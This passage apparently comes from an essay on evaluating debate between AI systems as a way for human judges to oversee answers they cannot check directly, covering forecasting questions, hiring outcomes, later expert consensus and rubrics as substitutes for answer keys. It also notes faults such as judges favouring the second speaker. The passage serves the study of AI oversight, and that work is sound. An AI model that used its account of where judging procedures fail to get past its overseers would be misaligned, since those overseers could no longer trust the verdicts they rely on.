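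Bowkis and colleagues say that training AI systems on tasks people can evaluate will help with tasks people cannot evaluate only if the two kinds of task are tightly coupled and remain so when the system moves from training to real use. Designers could look for signs of this coupling by running one experiment on questions that leave progressively more to judgement, such as questions about programs, medical claims and legal judgements, with the same judges and debaters throughout. If the benefit of debate shrank along the series, it would be unwise to assume any benefit for questions with no answer key. Existing studies cannot be compared in this way because they differ in judges, debaters and baselines.

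Designers can also check part of the mechanism without right answers. They can see whether the judge checks the critic's objections or merely repeats them, and a judge who stops checking when the critic speaks is a bad sign on any question. They do need an answer key to test whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting mistakes.

### Substitutes for an answer key

Some questions can be answered only after an event has happened. Judges could state probabilities before the event, with and without a debate, and experimenters could score those probabilities afterwards. Prediction markets already collect suitable questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) draws 3,000 from more than 600,000 that the market Polymarket has resolved. Experimenters who use old questions have to make sure that the debaters did not learn the outcomes in training.

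These experiments also have to compare scores on the same questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses has a Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the coin tosses gets about 0.1, which looks better. A debate format could seem to succeed or fail because of the mix of questions.

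Delayed outcomes suit Eve's case less well. The employer will see how Eve performs only if she hires Eve, so a fair test would require interviewing and hiring some applicants at random, whatever the verdict. To detect an improvement from 60% to 70% correct by the usual statistical standards, the test would also need about 360 decisions with debate and 360 without, which would take 36 years for an employer who makes twenty such decisions a year.

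Later expert consensus can serve as the known answer when no single event settles a question. An experimenter could take a question that divided specialists a few years ago but has since been resolved, give debaters only the evidence available at the time, and see whether judges reach the later view. A large new trial might resolve the caffeine question. But the disputes that specialists settle are probably easier than those that remain open, so success with them could be misleading. The consensus could also be wrong. Even the answer keys for programming problems contain errors. In the coding experiment, debates on a benchmark called BigCodeBench exposed tests that did not match the problem descriptions.

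When the criteria for a good answer are vague, researchers often write a rubric, a list of features the answer should have. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that people judge open-ended work inconsistently and need considerable training and supervision to write good rubrics. Rubrics written by AI alone were too easy to satisfy, with average scores of 98.3% on writing tasks and 88.7% on data visualisation. If nearly every answer gets full marks, the scores cannot show whether debate improved the answers. A stricter rubric would help, but its writers would still be choosing what counts as a good answer.

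None of these substitutes settles a conflict of values like the one over the kidney, but experimenters can still look for faults that everyone would recognise. Carro and colleagues found that when debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models, which is a defect whichever answer is right. Reversing the order of the speakers or changing the patients' names would expose some such faults, but a procedure that always favours the younger patient could pass both tests.
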